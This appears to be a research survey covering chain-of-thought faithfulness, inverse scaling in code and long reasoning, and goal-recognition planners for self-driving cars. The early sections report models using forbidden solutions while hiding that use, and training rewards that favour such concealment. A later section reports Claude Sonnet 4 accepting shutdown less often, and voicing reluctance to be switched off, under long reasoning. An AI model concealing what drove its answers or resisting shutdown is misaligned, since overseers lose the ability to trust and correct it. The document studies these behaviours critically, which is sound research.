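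In *Truthful or Fabricated?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) tested whether training makes written reasoning less faithful. In their "Math Book" task, Llama-3.1-8B had to solve a multiple-choice problem, and the prompt included the solution and an instruction not to use it. In "BiasQA", it had to choose "his" or "her" in a sentence about, for example, a toolmaker, without relying on stereotypes about the profession.

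The researchers tested whether the model used the forbidden information by replacing that information with natural text and rerunning each example. They swapped the solution for one to an unrelated problem, or "toolmaker" for "person". This avoids the gaps that masking creates, but someone has to decide in advance what to replace.

Before further training, the model's accuracy on Math Book was 18.1 percentage points higher when the solution was available. The share of responses in which the model said it had used the solution rose by only 1.6 points. The model was therefore using the solution without mentioning it.

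Ferreira and colleagues suspected that training would make this worse because of the *reward model*, a second model that scores responses during training. It receives the prompt and the response, but no information about how the model being trained reached its answer. That model loses points for disobeying the instruction if it admits to using the solution, but gets full credit if it copies the answer and makes up a derivation.

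A reward model first chose the best of 16 responses. On Math Book, accuracy rose from 75.2 to 93.6 per cent, while admissions fell from 2.7 to 1.7 per cent. The advantage from having the solution shrank from 18.8 to 15.0 points, so most of the gain probably came from choosing better answers in general, not from more concealed copying. BiasQA gives stronger evidence of concealment, because the effect of naming the profession grew from 7.6 to 20.9 points while admissions rose by only 7 points.

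The researchers then trained the model to prefer the responses that the reward model scored highest. They also tried a remedy in which they replaced the forbidden information and, if the model's answer changed, added a sentence to the original response stating that the model had used that information. The reward model could then penalise its use. A stricter version also required the original answer to be correct, or stereotypical in BiasQA, and the new answer not to be.

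The table gives the percentage of explanations that were unfaithful with the larger of two reward models. An explanation counts as unfaithful if the model gave the correct or stereotypical answer only when the forbidden information was present, and the explanation did not mention that information. "Majority" means the most common of 16 answers.

| Training | Math Book: one answer | Math Book: majority | BiasQA: one answer | BiasQA: majority |
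|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.8 | 27.2 | 13.7 | 14.1 |
| Ordinary rewards | 27.2 | 33.9 | 20.8 | 25.0 |
| Admission added if the answer changed | 28.3 | 35.2 | 10.7 | 7.5 |
| Stricter version | 23.6 | 32.5 | 12.3 | 11.7 |

Ordinary rewards made explanations less faithful in all four columns, but with the smaller reward model they made BiasQA explanations slightly more faithful. The remedy worked well on BiasQA. On Math Book, only the stricter version helped, and only slightly. That version requires the researchers to know the right answer.

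Some of the "unfaithful" cases may be due to chance. Without training, the model went from wrong to right on 24.8 per cent of Math Book problems when the solution was available, without mentioning the solution. Accuracy rose by only 18.1 points, so the model must have gone from right to wrong on at least 6.7 per cent of problems. Having the solution is unlikely to have caused those errors, so small changes to the prompt probably alter some answers for unrelated reasons.

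Other research supports the concern about reward models. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) used GPT-4o as a reward model. It preferred unfaithful responses to faithful ones 63 per cent of the time for a Gemini model and 71 per cent for a Qwen model.

Llama-3.1-8B is a small model, and larger ones may do better. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for models that argued for the same answer to contradictory questions, such as yes to both "Is A larger than B?" and "Is B larger than A?" MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, lists rates from 13 per cent for GPT-4o-mini to 0.04 per cent for Claude Sonnet 3.7 with extended reasoning. But a model that passes this test can still give an explanation that leaves out what influenced its answer. Arcuschin and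 colleagues describe consistent behaviour as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness to the internal computation.

### What would count as the right explanation

People can't tell what a large network is doing from its answers, so researchers need cases where they already know at least part of the explanation. They can build a network that works in only one way, as De Cao and colleagues did, or control one influence on a real model, as Math Book does with the solution. Controlling an influence shows whether it mattered but not how the model used it.

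Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, apply a similar check to whole chains of reasoning. They first identify the earlier steps that each step logically needs, and then measure how much the model's prediction of that step also depends on the other earlier steps:

I(step; other earlier steps | question, needed steps)

The measure is mutual information, calculated with the question and the needed steps already given. If it is zero, the steps that appear to support a conclusion account for all of the model's dependence on its earlier reasoning. To validate the measure, Liu and colleagues planted hidden dependencies and confirmed that the score responded. This test can't show whether the measure would detect other kinds of dependence.

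They also found little consistent relation between how faithful an explanation was and whether the answer was correct. This is not surprising, because an explanation can accurately describe faulty reasoning, as *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) points out.

An explanation can leave out an influence and still contain steps the model used. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) reports that hints in a prompt can change the answer through the written reasoning even when the model never mentions them. In Math Book, for example, the solution might help the model write a correct derivation, which then leads to the answer. The derivation would be an incomplete explanation, but the model would still have used it.

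Researchers can test whether a model uses its written steps by cutting its reasoning short and asking for an answer. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, did this after every sentence. They tested three open models, using only problems where reasoning made a clear difference. The answer usually became fixed around the middle of the reasoning, often after a single sentence. The models went on to write that they were checking or doubting their answer, but this rarely changed it.

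The team also changed numbers in the reasoning of one model, gpt-oss-20b, on competition mathematics problems. The model kept its answer in 61 per cent of runs when they altered a fifth of the numbers before the answer became fixed, and in 95 per cent when they altered a fifth of the numbers afterwards. When they altered half of the later numbers, it kept its answer in 72 per cent of runs. The later steps may therefore matter more than the first test suggests, or the wrong numbers may have confused the model, as missing words can.

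## When larger models or longer reasoning give worse answers

Developers can usually improve a language model's answers by making the model larger or letting it reason longer before answering. *Inverse scaling* is the exception, where performance falls as size or reasoning increases. Edinburgh researchers found one case in short Python programs, where larger models were more confident in a wrong answer. They later helped to find other cases, where models answered an easy question correctly when they responded immediately but incorrectly after long reasoning.

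### Swapped names in Python

In Python, `len` returns the length of something and `print` displays it. Python also lets a programmer exchange the two names, as in the first line of this program:

```
len, print = print, len

def show_size(x):
    len(print(x))
```

From then on, `print` measures and `len` displays, so the last line is correct. In an ordinary program it would be `print(len(x))`.

*The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail* (Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues, 2023) tested whether language models take into account a swap of two built-in names in code. Three of the four authors were at Edinburgh and the other was at Heriot-Watt. They took 1,000 functions from public code on GitHub and added a line at the top of each that swapped two of the built-in names the function used. They then compared the probabilities that a model gave to the original function, which the swap had made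 wrong, and to a corrected version with the names exchanged. Every model gave the wrong version the higher probability every time.

With accuracy at zero throughout, a larger model could do worse only by being more confident. The researchers measured this with a loss:

loss = −log [p(right) / (p(right) + p(wrong))]

A model that gives the right version a tenth of the combined probability has a loss of 2.3, and one that gives it a hundredth has a loss of 4.6. The loss rose steadily with size in OpenAI's original GPT-3 models, which ranged from 0.35 to 175 billion weights, and a little less regularly in Meta's OPT models. Salesforce's CodeGen models, which had extra training on code, showed little trend. OpenAI's Codex models improved with size, but there were only two. No family had more than six sizes, so all these trends are imprecise.

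A larger model is better at predicting ordinary Python, in which `print(len(x))` is very common, so it also assigns that code a higher probability where it is wrong. When the researchers swapped less standard functions, the GPT-3 models still assigned the wrong version a higher probability than the correct one, but by a smaller margin. McKenna and colleagues found something similar in their entailment tests, where models reasoned worse about common names than about rare ones.

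These probabilities estimate what people would write, and a model might still be able to work out which version is correct. The team therefore showed both versions to chat models and asked which was more likely to be correct. Guessing would score 50 per cent, but two Claude models scored between 10 and 18 per cent, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored below 4 per cent. In one conversation, GPT-4 incorrectly wrote `print(len(x))`, then correctly explained that the first line had swapped the two functions. It needed leading questions and three attempts to produce the right program.

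Newer small models did no better. In *Program Semantic Inequivalence Game with Large Language Models* (2025), Miceli Barone and Vaishak Belle of Edinburgh and Ali Payani of Cisco report that GPT-4o-mini chose the right version 1.65 per cent of the time and GPT-4.1-nano 2.8 per cent. They tried to improve this with a game in which one copy of a model alters a program and another has to find an input for which the original and altered programs behave differently. Training on the game raised GPT-4o-mini's score to 5.35 per cent, but GPT-4.1-nano's fell slightly, to 2.5 per cent.

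DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, scored 94 per cent on a tenth of the test. Miceli-Barone and colleagues had concluded in 2023 that language models lacked a deep understanding of code and that size alone would not provide it. R1's score suggests that their conclusion about understanding was too general. It doesn't show whether size alone would be enough, because R1 is both much larger than the two small models and trained differently.

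Misleading names can also make models misread ordinary code. In *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026), Shen, Xi and colleagues renamed the functions and variables in working code after those in unrelated programs, without changing what the code did. The models' answers often followed the misleading names, even after changes to the prompt or extra training. But the models were old ones, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini.

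When Miceli Barone and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to reason step by step, its accuracy at recognising security fixes in Python code fell from 82.4 to 73.6 per cent. They suggest that the extra text gave the model more chances to abandon a correct first judgement.

### Varying the length of reasoning

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) designed tasks to bring out cases where longer reasoning gives worse answers. "Test-time compute" here means the number of tokens a model writes as reasoning before it answers. Aryo Gema did the work in the Anthropic Fellows Program, a research programme run by Claude's developer, while a doctoral student at Edinburgh. Gema's supervisors, Beatrice Alex and Pasquale Minervini, were also among the 14 authors, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Why more thinking isn't always better* (2025).

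Gema developed the tasks and ran most of the experiments. Alex and Minervini commented on the draft and helped with the writing, and Ethan Perez of Anthropic oversaw the project. Edinburgh's contribution was therefore mainly Gema's work.

The team tested three Claude models, three OpenAI models and three open models, and varied the length of reasoning in two ways. In *controlled overthinking*, they gave the model a budget of between 0 and 16,384 tokens and told it to use them all. For OpenAI's models, they used the built-in low, medium and high settings instead. They then compared average accuracy at each budget.

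In *natural overthinking*, the team prompted for step-by-step reasoning without mentioning length. They collected five answers to each question, ranked them from shortest to longest, and compared accuracy across the five ranks. Because every question contributes one answer to each rank, hard questions can't make the long answers look worse.

### Counting to two

In the simplest tasks, the model has to count two things. In Gema and colleagues' example, someone has an apple and an orange, a friend says there is a 61 per cent probability that the fruits are a Red Delicious and a navel orange, and the model has to say how many fruits the person has. The set included 2,500 questions with distracting statements about numbers and 2,500 with distracting pieces of Python code. Each question had one to five distractors, and the answer was always 2.

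With numerical distractors, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100 per cent with little or no reasoning to about 85 to 90 per cent with long reasoning. With Python distractors and a set reasoning budget, it fell to about 80 per cent. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70 to 30 per cent with five numerical distractors, but only when it chose how long to reason. OpenAI's o3 was much more stable on the numerical version, perhaps partly because it wrote less.

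An example from Claude Opus 4 shows how longer reasoning can lead to a worse answer. The prompt mentions a board game and a video game, a 13 per cent chance that they came from abroad, and a friend who thinks the total number of games is even and no more than 38. Without extended reasoning, the model answered 2. With the largest reasoning budget, it reached 2 more than once but kept returning to the percentages as if they were relevant, and it eventually answered 26, which is 13 times 2.

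Using all the information in a prompt is often a good strategy, since most exam questions contain few irrelevant details. The type of distractor also mattered. Remarks about philosophy or cognitive biases lowered accuracy by at most about two percentage points, probably because they don't look like part of a calculation.

Familiar wording can also mislead a model. The team wrote 812 trivial questions that resemble famous puzzles. In one, a room of n people has a 50.7 per cent chance that two share a birthday, and the model has to say how many rooms there are. Models often identified the birthday paradox and began to solve it, although the answer is 1. Adding distractors made o3 more accurate on these questions, apparently because the puzzles became harder to recognise.

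### Predicting grades

The second type of task used real data. The model had to predict a student's grade, from 0 to 10, from details such as hours of study, hours of sleep and level of stress. Gema and colleagues measured the typical error over 500 students:

RMSE = √[(1/n) Σ (predicted grade − actual grade)²]

Study time was by far the best predictor of grades, with a correlation of 0.73. One student, whose actual grade was 7.3, studied for 6.2 hours a day and reported 9 hours of physical activity. Claude Opus 4 predicted 7.2 without reasoning, 6.7 with a small reasoning budget and 5 with the largest. In its longer answers, the model gave more and more weight to exhaustion and lack of sleep. Across the whole group, sleep and stress predicted grades much less well than study time did, though the model's explanation is plausible for a single student.

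Adding 8 or 16 other students and their grades to the prompt made every model more accurate and, in all but o3-mini, stopped longer reasoning from making answers worse. With these examples, the models could look for a similar student instead of relying on general assumptions about what affects grades.

However, the examples have to be representative. In another version, the researchers divided students into groups so that studying more was associated with lower grades within each group but higher grades overall. When the examples came from the same group as the student, the typical error was about 0.2. When they came from a different group, it was between 1.2 and 1.5, and more reasoning did not reduce it.

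### Logic puzzles and what causes the errors

The third type consisted of 200 logic puzzles. A typical puzzle describes eight people in a row, each with a different hobby, sport, favourite flower and so on. It gives dozens of clues, such as "the squash player is immediately to the left of the person who likes fishing", and the model has to work out, for example, where the supporter of a particular football team is.

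The results depended heavily on how the researchers varied reasoning length. The table, based on Gema and colleagues' summary, counts how many of the nine models clearly got worse or better with longer reasoning. They treated a change as clear only if it exceeded two percentage points in accuracy, or 0.05 in the typical error for grades, and the confidence intervals did not overlap.

| Task | Set budget: worse | Set budget: better | Natural length: worse | Natural length: better |
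|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, numerical distractors | 3 | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| Counting, Python distractors | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Grades, no examples | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Grades, with examples | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Logic puzzles | 0 | 4 | 9 | 0 |

When the model chose how long to reason, longer reasoning was associated with worse results in 21 of the 45 combinations of model and task, and with better results in none. When the researchers set the reasoning budget, larger budgets worsened results in 11 combinations and improved them in 11. On the puzzles, the two methods gave opposite results.

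Gema and colleagues suggest that models are more prone to overthinking when they decide how much to reason. But a model that makes an early mistake in a puzzle will run into contradictions, write more while trying to resolve them, and probably still get the wrong answer. In that case, the mistake would cause the longer reasoning rather than result from it. The longest puzzle answers did contain a lot of second-guessing, which is consistent with either explanation. The 2026 survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* also reports that wrong answers often come with longer reasoning than right ones.

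The set budgets are better evidence that length causes errors, because the researchers chose them in advance. Eight of the 11 declines with set budgets were in Claude models, so this evidence is mostly about one company's models in 2025. Telling models to use every token might itself have encouraged them to look for complications in a trivial question. The researchers therefore also told models that they need not use the whole budget, and the Claude models still got worse at counting with numerical distractors.

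### Statements about being switched off

Gema and colleagues also gave the models 15 sets of multiple-choice questions about topics such as seeking power, accepting changes to their goals and being shut down. In one question, they told the model that its developers had decided to unplug it after building a better assistant, and asked whether it was "okay with that".

On 953 questions of this kind, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the answer that accepts shutdown 60 per cent of the time without extended reasoning and 47 per cent with the most reasoning. It usually denied any wish to survive in its short answers, but in long ones it wrote of "a deep reluctance" to lose the ability to help people, often adding that it could not tell whether this preference was real or simulated.

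Claude Sonnet 4 was the only model with a consistent decline on these questions. With longer reasoning, OpenAI's o3 accepted shutdown slightly more often, from 72 to 76 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 stayed at about 71 or 72 per cent. Most of the other 14 question sets showed little or no trend for most models. The researchers focused on the shutdown questions because the pattern there was clear. With 135 combinations of model and question set, a few trends would probably appear by chance, but a change of 13 points is large for chance alone.

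The result shows that a model's score on a safety questionnaire can depend on how long it reasons. A developer who tests only short answers could miss this, and Gema and colleagues sensibly recommend testing at a range of lengths.

This result is much weaker evidence about whether Claude Sonnet 4 would resist being switched off. The model had no means of preventing a shutdown and nothing to gain from its answer. Someone can admit to disliking a decision and still comply with it. The model's written reasoning doesn't settle the question, since it may not show what produced the answer. With only two options, random choices would accept shutdown about half the time, so 47 per cent is little evidence of a settled preference for survival.

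Answers to such questions can also change for irrelevant reasons. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) took shutdown questions from the same source and added an unrelated conversation to the prompt. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 84.4 to 53.7, while Claude Sonnet 4's changed much less. Because unrelated text can change the answers this much, they are poor evidence that a model has a stable aim.

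A better test would give a model a real task and a chance to interfere with its own shutdown, then vary the length of its reasoning. If longer reasoning led to more interference, that would be evidence of the kind of misalignment that matters for human oversight.

### How common the problem is

Gema and colleagues designed their tasks to make longer reasoning fail, so the results show that such failures exist but not how often they occur in normal use. On four standard sets of school arithmetic problems, the three models they tested did not get worse with longer reasoning, even on one set with irrelevant information added. However, the models wrote fewer than 1,000 tokens of reasoning on those problems, less than on the counting tasks, so this test did not cover reasoning as long.

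Longer reasoning also did little harm on tasks where larger models are known to do worse. One of these tasks redefines a familiar symbol, for example by setting π to 462, much as the Python test redefines `len`. Claude Sonnet 4 did better on it with longer reasoning, and o3 and o4-mini stayed about the same. Model size and reasoning length therefore seem to cause different failures. A larger model may rely more on a habit from training, which reasoning can correct, while long reasoning can make a model give weight to details it should ignore.

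The University of Edinburgh's announcement of the study says that models given more time "often get worse", which is true of these tasks but misleading about models in general. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), most of them at AISI, found that larger token budgets substantially improved results in advanced mathematics, cybersecurity and other hard subjects. Newer models usually scored higher than older ones when given large budgets.

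This is consistent with the counting results. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit answers repeatedly and, on many tasks, use tools, with budgets of millions of tokens. But they limited each call to the model to 16,000 tokens of reasoning, the level at which accuracy on one of their tests reportedly peaks. Many attempts with feedback can help even if one very long train of thought does not. In *FutureSim* (2026), a test of forecasting world events, GPT-5.5's forecasts became more accurate as its reasoning effort rose to "high", but the next setting up brought no further improvement.

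Studies in 2026 found that longer reasoning also did harm outside the original tasks. Lee and colleagues, from the Korean university KAIST and the company LG, added distracting material to 11 existing tests, including mathematics, questions about documents and tool use. Text written to resemble the question lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score from 77.8 to 48.0. When distractors were present, accuracy fell as models used more reasoning tokens. Giving the models tools helped with clean prompts but hurt with distracting ones, because the models relied on irrelevant results.

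Lee and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with an extra reward for picking out the useful information. With the most misleading distractors, its average score rose from 24.6 to 33.4. Rewarding only correct answers raised it to 31.5, so most of the gain came from ordinary training on prompts with distractors.

Some evidence suggests that longer reasoning also lowers accuracy on standard tests. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) measured how accurate six models would have been if they had stopped reasoning earlier on mathematics, science and programming problems. On average, their final accuracy was 5.6 to 13.4 percentage points below its peak. These figures probably overstate the harm, because the best stopping point was chosen after the results were known, and some points will look better by luck. Most of the later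 steps did not change accuracy.

Gema and Alexander Hägele, the second author of the 2025 study, went on to ask what kind of errors long reasoning produces. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) ran models repeatedly on the same tasks and divided their error into bias, which is the same on every run, and variance, which differs between runs:

incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

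If a model always answered 26 to the question about the games, its error would be all bias. If it answered 26 on one run, 13 on the next and 38 on another, much of the error would be variance. In every task and leading model measured, failures became more incoherent as models spent longer reasoning and acting. This looks more like unreliability than the steady pursuit of a wrong aim, and taking a vote among several attempts can reduce such errors. But incoherence is the share of total error due to variance, so it can rise even when systematic errors are as common as before.

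## Predicting other drivers' goals and planning around them

A self-driving car has a second or so to decide what to do, so it can't reason at length or take a vote among many attempts. Much of that decision depends on what other drivers are about to do. Waiting until the road is clear may take a long time at a busy junction. Researchers at Edinburgh and the British self-driving company Five AI built a system called IGP2 that estimates where each nearby driver is going and looks for gaps that the driver's route will leave.

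Albrecht, Brewitt and colleagues (2020) described the system in *Interpretable Goal-based Prediction and Planning for Autonomous Driving*, which they presented at the robotics conference ICRA in 2021. All seven authors listed Five AI as an affiliation, and five of them, including Stefano Albrecht and Subramanian Ramamoorthy, also listed Edinburgh. Albrecht now leads the Autonomous Agents Research Group at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, according to the group.

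### Manoeuvres and macro actions

A *manoeuvre* in IGP2 is a basic driving action: following a lane, changing lane to the left or right, turning left or right, giving way, or stopping. Each has conditions for starting and ending. For example, a car can change lane to the left only if there is a lane on that side going the same way, and the manoeuvre ends when the car is in that lane and pointing along it. Each manoeuvre also supplies a path and target speeds, which IGP2 smooths to keep acceleration and braking within set limits.

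A *macro action* combines manoeuvres that usually go together. For example, "exit right" means following the lane to the junction, giving way to traffic in the relevant lanes and turning right. Planning with macro actions avoids the combinatorial explosion that Lighthill described. A planner that chose among five steering and speed settings ten times a second would have 5¹⁰⁰ possible ten-second plans, while one that chose among five macro actions at each of five steps would have at most 3,125.

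### Working out a driver's goal

*Inverse planning* starts from actions and looks for the goal that best explains them, the reverse of ordinary planning, which looks for actions that reach a given goal.

For each nearby car, IGP2 lists the places it could be heading for, such as the ends of the visible roads. It then plans two routes to each place, using a standard search method called A*. One is the best route from where the car first came into view. The other begins with what the car has actually done since then and continues in the best way from its present position. IGP2 gives each route a reward based on driving time, smoothness, the sharpness of its bends and the distance kept from the car in front. If the driver really is heading for that place, the actions so far should have cost little reward. The likelihood of the observed driving, given a goal G, is:

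L(s₁:ₜ | G) = exp(β(r̄ − r̂))

Here s₁:ₜ is what the car has done up to time t, r̂ is the reward for the best route from the start, and r̄ is the reward for the route that includes what the car has done. The scale β, which Albrecht and colleagues set to 1, controls how strongly a wasteful action counts against a goal. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each goal:

p(G | s₁:ₜ) ∝ L(s₁:ₜ | G) p(G)

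The prior p(G) is the goal's probability before the car has done anything, and the symbol ∝ means that IGP2 rescales the results to add up to 1.

Suppose a car moves into the right-hand lane and slows down before a junction. If its goal is to turn right, its reward is 0.2 lower than on the best route. If its goal is to go straight on, its reward is 2.0 lower. The likelihoods are exp(−0.2), or 0.819, and exp(−2.0), or 0.135. With equal priors, the probability of turning right is 0.819 / (0.819 + 0.135), or about 0.86, and that of going straight on is about 0.14. With β = 2 instead of 1, the probability of turning right would be about 0.97.

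### Choosing the car's own actions

IGP2 uses these probabilities in a *Monte Carlo tree search*, which estimates how good an action is by simulating many possible futures that begin with it. Before each simulation, the search randomly picks a goal and a route for every other car, according to their probabilities. In the team's tests, it ran 30 simulations every second. In the example above, the other car would turn right in about 26 of them and go straight in about 4.

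The search then picks a macro action for the self-driving car, simulates the result, and repeats this until the car reaches its goal, crashes or has used five macro actions. It uses the outcome to update the estimated value of each action that led to it. The search favours actions that have gone well so far but also tries those it has rarely tested. After the last simulation, the car starts the action with the highest estimated value.

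The choice depends on the penalty for a collision. Suppose, using invented values, that pulling out now is worth 0.8 if the other car turns right and −1 if it goes straight on and the cars collide, while waiting is always worth 0.5. Pulling out has an average value of 0.86 × 0.8 − 0.14 × 1, or about 0.55, so the car pulls out despite a 14 per cent chance of a collision. If a collision is worth −10, the average is −0.71 and the car waits. Albrecht and colleagues used −1 for a collision, the same value as for a simulation that ended before the car reached its goal, but a car on a real road would need a much larger penalty.

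Thirty simulations are also too few to cover unlikely events reliably. If another driver has a 2 per cent chance of doing something dangerous, there is about a 55 per cent chance (0.98³⁰) that none of the 30 simulations includes it.

### Driving times in simulation

The team tested IGP2 in four simulated situations, with 100 variations of each. In the first, a car moves in front of IGP2's car and slows for an exit, so IGP2's car changes lane to avoid being held up. At a junction, another car with right of way has stopped. It would have no reason to stop if it were going straight on, so it is probably waiting for an oncoming car to pass before turning, which gives IGP2's car time to pull out. At a roundabout, a car moves to the outer lane and slows, which suggests it is about to leave. In the last, a driver stops short of a queue, apparently to let IGP2's car merge.

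The table gives the average driving time in seconds. The "most likely goal" version of IGP2 considers only the most probable goal and route for each car. The next two methods use the same tree search but predict that other cars will stay in their lane at a constant speed, either their current speed or their average over the last two seconds. The cautious method always waits until oncoming traffic with priority has passed.

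| Method | Lane change | Junction | Roundabout | Merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IGP2 | 5.97 | 7.24 | 8.54 | 10.83 |
| IGP2, most likely goal only | 5.99 | 7.23 | 8.36 | 10.40 |
| Constant present speed | 6.04 | 9.80 | 10.49 | 12.83 |
| Constant average speed | 6.01 | 11.31 | 10.49 | 13.59 |
| Cautious | 6.01 | 12.89 | 10.90 | 16.78 |

At the junction, IGP2 took 44 per cent less time than the cautious method and 26 per cent less than the better of the constant-speed methods. It saved almost no time in the lane-change test, because every method changed lane to pass the slowing car.

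According to a plain-language article by Brewitt (2020), IGP2 and the cautious method also completed all 20 routes through two randomly generated towns, and IGP2 was faster on almost every one. A third method, which planned only one macro action ahead, completed none because it kept taking wrong turns.

These tests favoured IGP2. The simulated drivers chose from the same manoeuvres that IGP2 uses to interpret them, so its assumption about how people drive was true by design. A simulated detector also assigned 90 per cent probability to each car's actual manoeuvre. None of the rival methods used a neural network trained on real traffic, although such networks were already commonly used to predict other cars' movements.

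### Drivers who do not behave as expected

IGP2 assumes that drivers are roughly rational, meaning that they take efficient routes to their goals. To test this, the researchers changed the roundabout and merging situations so that the other car slowed down as if to exit or stop, then suddenly accelerated and went straight on. The version that considered only the most likely goal crashed in 2 to 3 per cent of runs, while the full system never did. Brewitt warned that the simpler version, although slightly faster, could be dangerous in real life.

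Keeping the less likely goals in the simulations is a sensible precaution, but this test is weak evidence of how much it helps. If each situation was again run 100 times, the difference was only about five crashes in 200 runs, which could be due to chance. The test also covered only one kind of irrational behaviour, while real drivers hesitate, miss their exits and change their minds.

A driver may also have a goal that isn't on IGP2's list, such as looking for a parking space. The probabilities would not show this, because Bayes' rule always makes those of the listed goals add up to 1. In the earlier example, the losses of reward were 0.2 and 2.0. If they had been 5.0 and 6.8, neither goal would explain what the driver did, but the probabilities would still be 0.86 and 0.14 because they depend only on the difference between the losses. Brewitt suggests adding a check for cars whose goals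 or manoeuvres the system does not recognise.

### Vehicles that the car cannot see

Even a rational driver with a listed goal can mislead IGP2 by reacting to something that IGP2's car cannot detect. Suppose a car has stopped and left a gap in front of it. The driver may be letting IGP2's car in, or may be waiting to turn until an oncoming car, hidden from IGP2's car by a building, has passed. If IGP2's car enters the gap, it may hit the oncoming car.

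Hanna, Rahman and colleagues (2021), also from Five AI and Edinburgh, addressed this in *Interpretable Goal Recognition in the Presence of Occluded Factors for Autonomous Vehicles*. Their method, GOFI, estimates the driver's goal and the presence of hidden vehicles together. It repeats the inverse planning for every combination of a goal g and a possible hidden situation z, then weights each result by both priors:

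p(g, z | s₁:ₜ) ∝ L(s₁:ₜ | g, z) p(g) p(z)

The other driver's behaviour in effect serves as an extra sensor. Suppose, using invented numbers, that stopping has a likelihood of 0.61 if the driver is letting the car in, 0.05 if the driver wants to turn and nothing is coming, and 1 if the driver wants to turn and a car is coming. Leaving hidden cars out of the calculation gives a 92 per cent probability that the driver is letting the car in. If a hidden car has a prior probability of 10 per cent, as in the team's tests, this falls to 81 per cent, and the probability of a hidden car rises to 21 per cent. A tree search would then include the hidden car in about a fifth of its simulations, which could reveal that pulling out might cause a crash.

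The researchers tested GOFI in four situations, each with a hidden pedestrian or vehicle. A version that inferred only goals, as IGP2 does, crashed more often than GOFI and gave the true goal a lower probability. In one situation, it came to assign a high probability to the wrong goal. In further tests of three of the situations, the hidden pedestrian or vehicle eventually came into view. GOFI avoided every collision in these tests, but the goal-only version sometimes detected the danger too late, partly because it planned only once a second.

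The team chose these situations because hidden objects mattered in them. In two variations with nothing hidden, the goal-only version identified the true goal better. GOFI also requires a lot of computing because it needs two plans for each goal and each combination of hidden vehicles being present or absent. With k possible hiding places, there are 2ᵏ combinations, so four hiding places and three goals would require 2 × 3 × 16, or 96, plans for each observed car. The possible hiding places must be known in advance.

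### GRIT: replacing the search with decision trees

IGP2's predictions are easy to interpret but slow to compute, and its complicated search makes general properties hard to prove. *GRIT*, by Edinburgh's Brewitt, Gyevnar and Albrecht (2021), replaces inverse planning with decision trees trained on recorded traffic.

A decision tree is a series of simple tests. GRIT's trees use features such as the car's speed, its angle in the lane, whether it is in the correct lane for the goal, and the distance to oncoming traffic. Each goal starts with a likelihood of 0.5, and each test result multiplies it by a weight. At one junction, a car in the correct lane for going straight on gets a weight of 1.97, but if it is also angled to the left, it gets a further weight of 0.30. The likelihood of going straight on is then 0.5 × 1.97 × 0.30, or about 0.3. An engineer can see from the tree that the likelihood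 fell because the car, though in the lane for going straight on, seems to be turning left.

Training chooses the tests that best separate cars with a given goal from the rest, and sets the weights from how many cars in each group pass each test. Because some goals are much more common than others, the researchers scale the two groups to count equally. For example, suppose 200 of 1,000 recorded samples have the goal, and a test leaves 50 that have it and 50 that don't. That is a quarter of the samples with the goal but only a sixteenth of the others, so the likelihood is 0.8, not 0.5. GRIT then applies Bayes' rule as IGP2 does, with priors based on how often drivers chose each goal in the recordings.

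The researchers used drone recordings of three junctions and a roundabout in Germany. They measured accuracy as the share of cases in which a method gave the true goal the highest probability. An LSTM, a type of neural network that processes sequences, was the most accurate overall. GRIT did about as well at two of the junctions and slightly worse at the third and the roundabout. Until the cars had almost reached their goals, GRIT did much better than another neural method, which generated many possible paths and counted where they ended.

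GRIT is fast because it makes at most seven tests for each goal and does not plan any routes. It spends most of its running time calculating the features. In a later test, GRIT took 4.9 milliseconds on average. The LSTM was faster in the original comparison, though it ran on a graphics processor and GRIT did not. GRIT's advantage over a neural network is therefore that what it will predict can be proved, rather than that it is faster or more accurate.

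### What a solver can prove

To prove a property, the researchers translate the trees into logical statements and use a program called Z3 to search for a case that violates the property. If Z3 proves that none exists, the property holds for every possible combination of feature values, not just those in a test set. Checking a property took an average of 65.2 milliseconds per tree. The same check on a neural network with millions of weights would usually be impractical.

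At one T-junction, Z3 confirmed that if a car is in the left-turn lane, GRIT always gives turning left the highest probability. The equivalent property for going straight on failed. Z3 found a case in which a car in the lane for going straight on is stationary and angled slightly to the left, and GRIT gives turning left a probability of 0.80. The researchers considered this a reasonable prediction. They then proved a weaker property, that if a car is in the lane for going straight on, GRIT always gives going straight on a probability of at least 0.2.

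They also checked all 47 trees for two properties. In 43 trees, being in the correct lane for a goal never makes that goal less likely. In 44, if a car has stopped and its route to a goal would cross an oncoming vehicle's path, that vehicle's presence never makes the goal less likely.

In the case that Z3 found at the T-junction, the stationary car has an acceleration of −1, which is impossible for a car that only drives forwards. Z3 considers every combination of numbers that the rules allow, including some that never occur on a road, so a failed proof does not always indicate a real problem. A successful proof guarantees only how GRIT responds to its features, not that the features are accurate, that the prediction is right or that the car will drive safely.

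### OGRIT: decision trees for partly hidden traffic

GRIT cannot handle missing information, and each of its trees works for only one goal at one junction. Brewitt, Tamborski and colleagues (2022) addressed both problems with OGRIT, in *Verifiable Goal Recognition for Autonomous Driving with Occlusions*. OGRIT has one tree for each type of goal, such as leaving a roundabout, so the same tree works in different places.

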